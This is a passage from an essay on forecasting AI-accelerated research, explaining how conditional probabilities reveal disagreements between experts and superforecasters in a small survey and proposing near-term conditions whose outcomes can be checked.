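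The experts' small change is hard to interpret because very different views can produce it. Suppose one expert is 97 percent sure that AI will manage the month-long projects, and gives acceleration a probability of 20.5 percent if it does and 4 percent if it doesn't. Another is 50 percent sure that AI will manage them, and gives acceleration 20.5 percent if it does and 19.5 percent if it doesn't. Both would report 20 percent overall and 20.5 percent on the condition that AI manages the projects. But the first thinks that automating research makes acceleration about five times as likely, while the second thinks it hardly matters. Telling them apart requires also asking how likely they think acceleration is if the condition fails.

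The disagreement returned under a stronger condition. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts in the survey considered a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. They can't have been disagreeing only about dates, because the question already assumed that AI could do the research. The remaining dispute was about whether research would run into another bottleneck.

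Participants were also asked about extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median was above 18 percent for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. This gap remained when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, so it comes mostly from different views about how AI progress affects the rest of the world. The medians are fragile because the survey had only 18 participants, and some of their estimates differed by several factors of ten. The survey is therefore more useful for locating the disagreements than for its probabilities.

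A condition on a forecast helps only if people can tell whether it has been met. The AI Futures Project now makes its forecasts conditional on AI progress going as fast as is technically feasible. This separates technical questions from political ones, but it also lets the project blame almost any miss on a company's caution or a government's intervention. It is much easier to check whether AI beats human researchers on month-long projects, provided someone chooses the projects and the judges beforehand.

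Nobody can score a conditional forecast if its condition is never met, so forecasters could start with conditions that companies may meet within a year. For example, if a randomised trial found that a new model doubled researchers' output, would the company's algorithms improve faster over the following year than over the one before? Someone who believes in strong feedback might say 80 percent, and someone who thinks compute is the bottleneck might say 40 percent. A yes would favour the first forecaster by two to one, which is as strong as the evidence from the Olympiad bet, and a no would favour the second by three to one.
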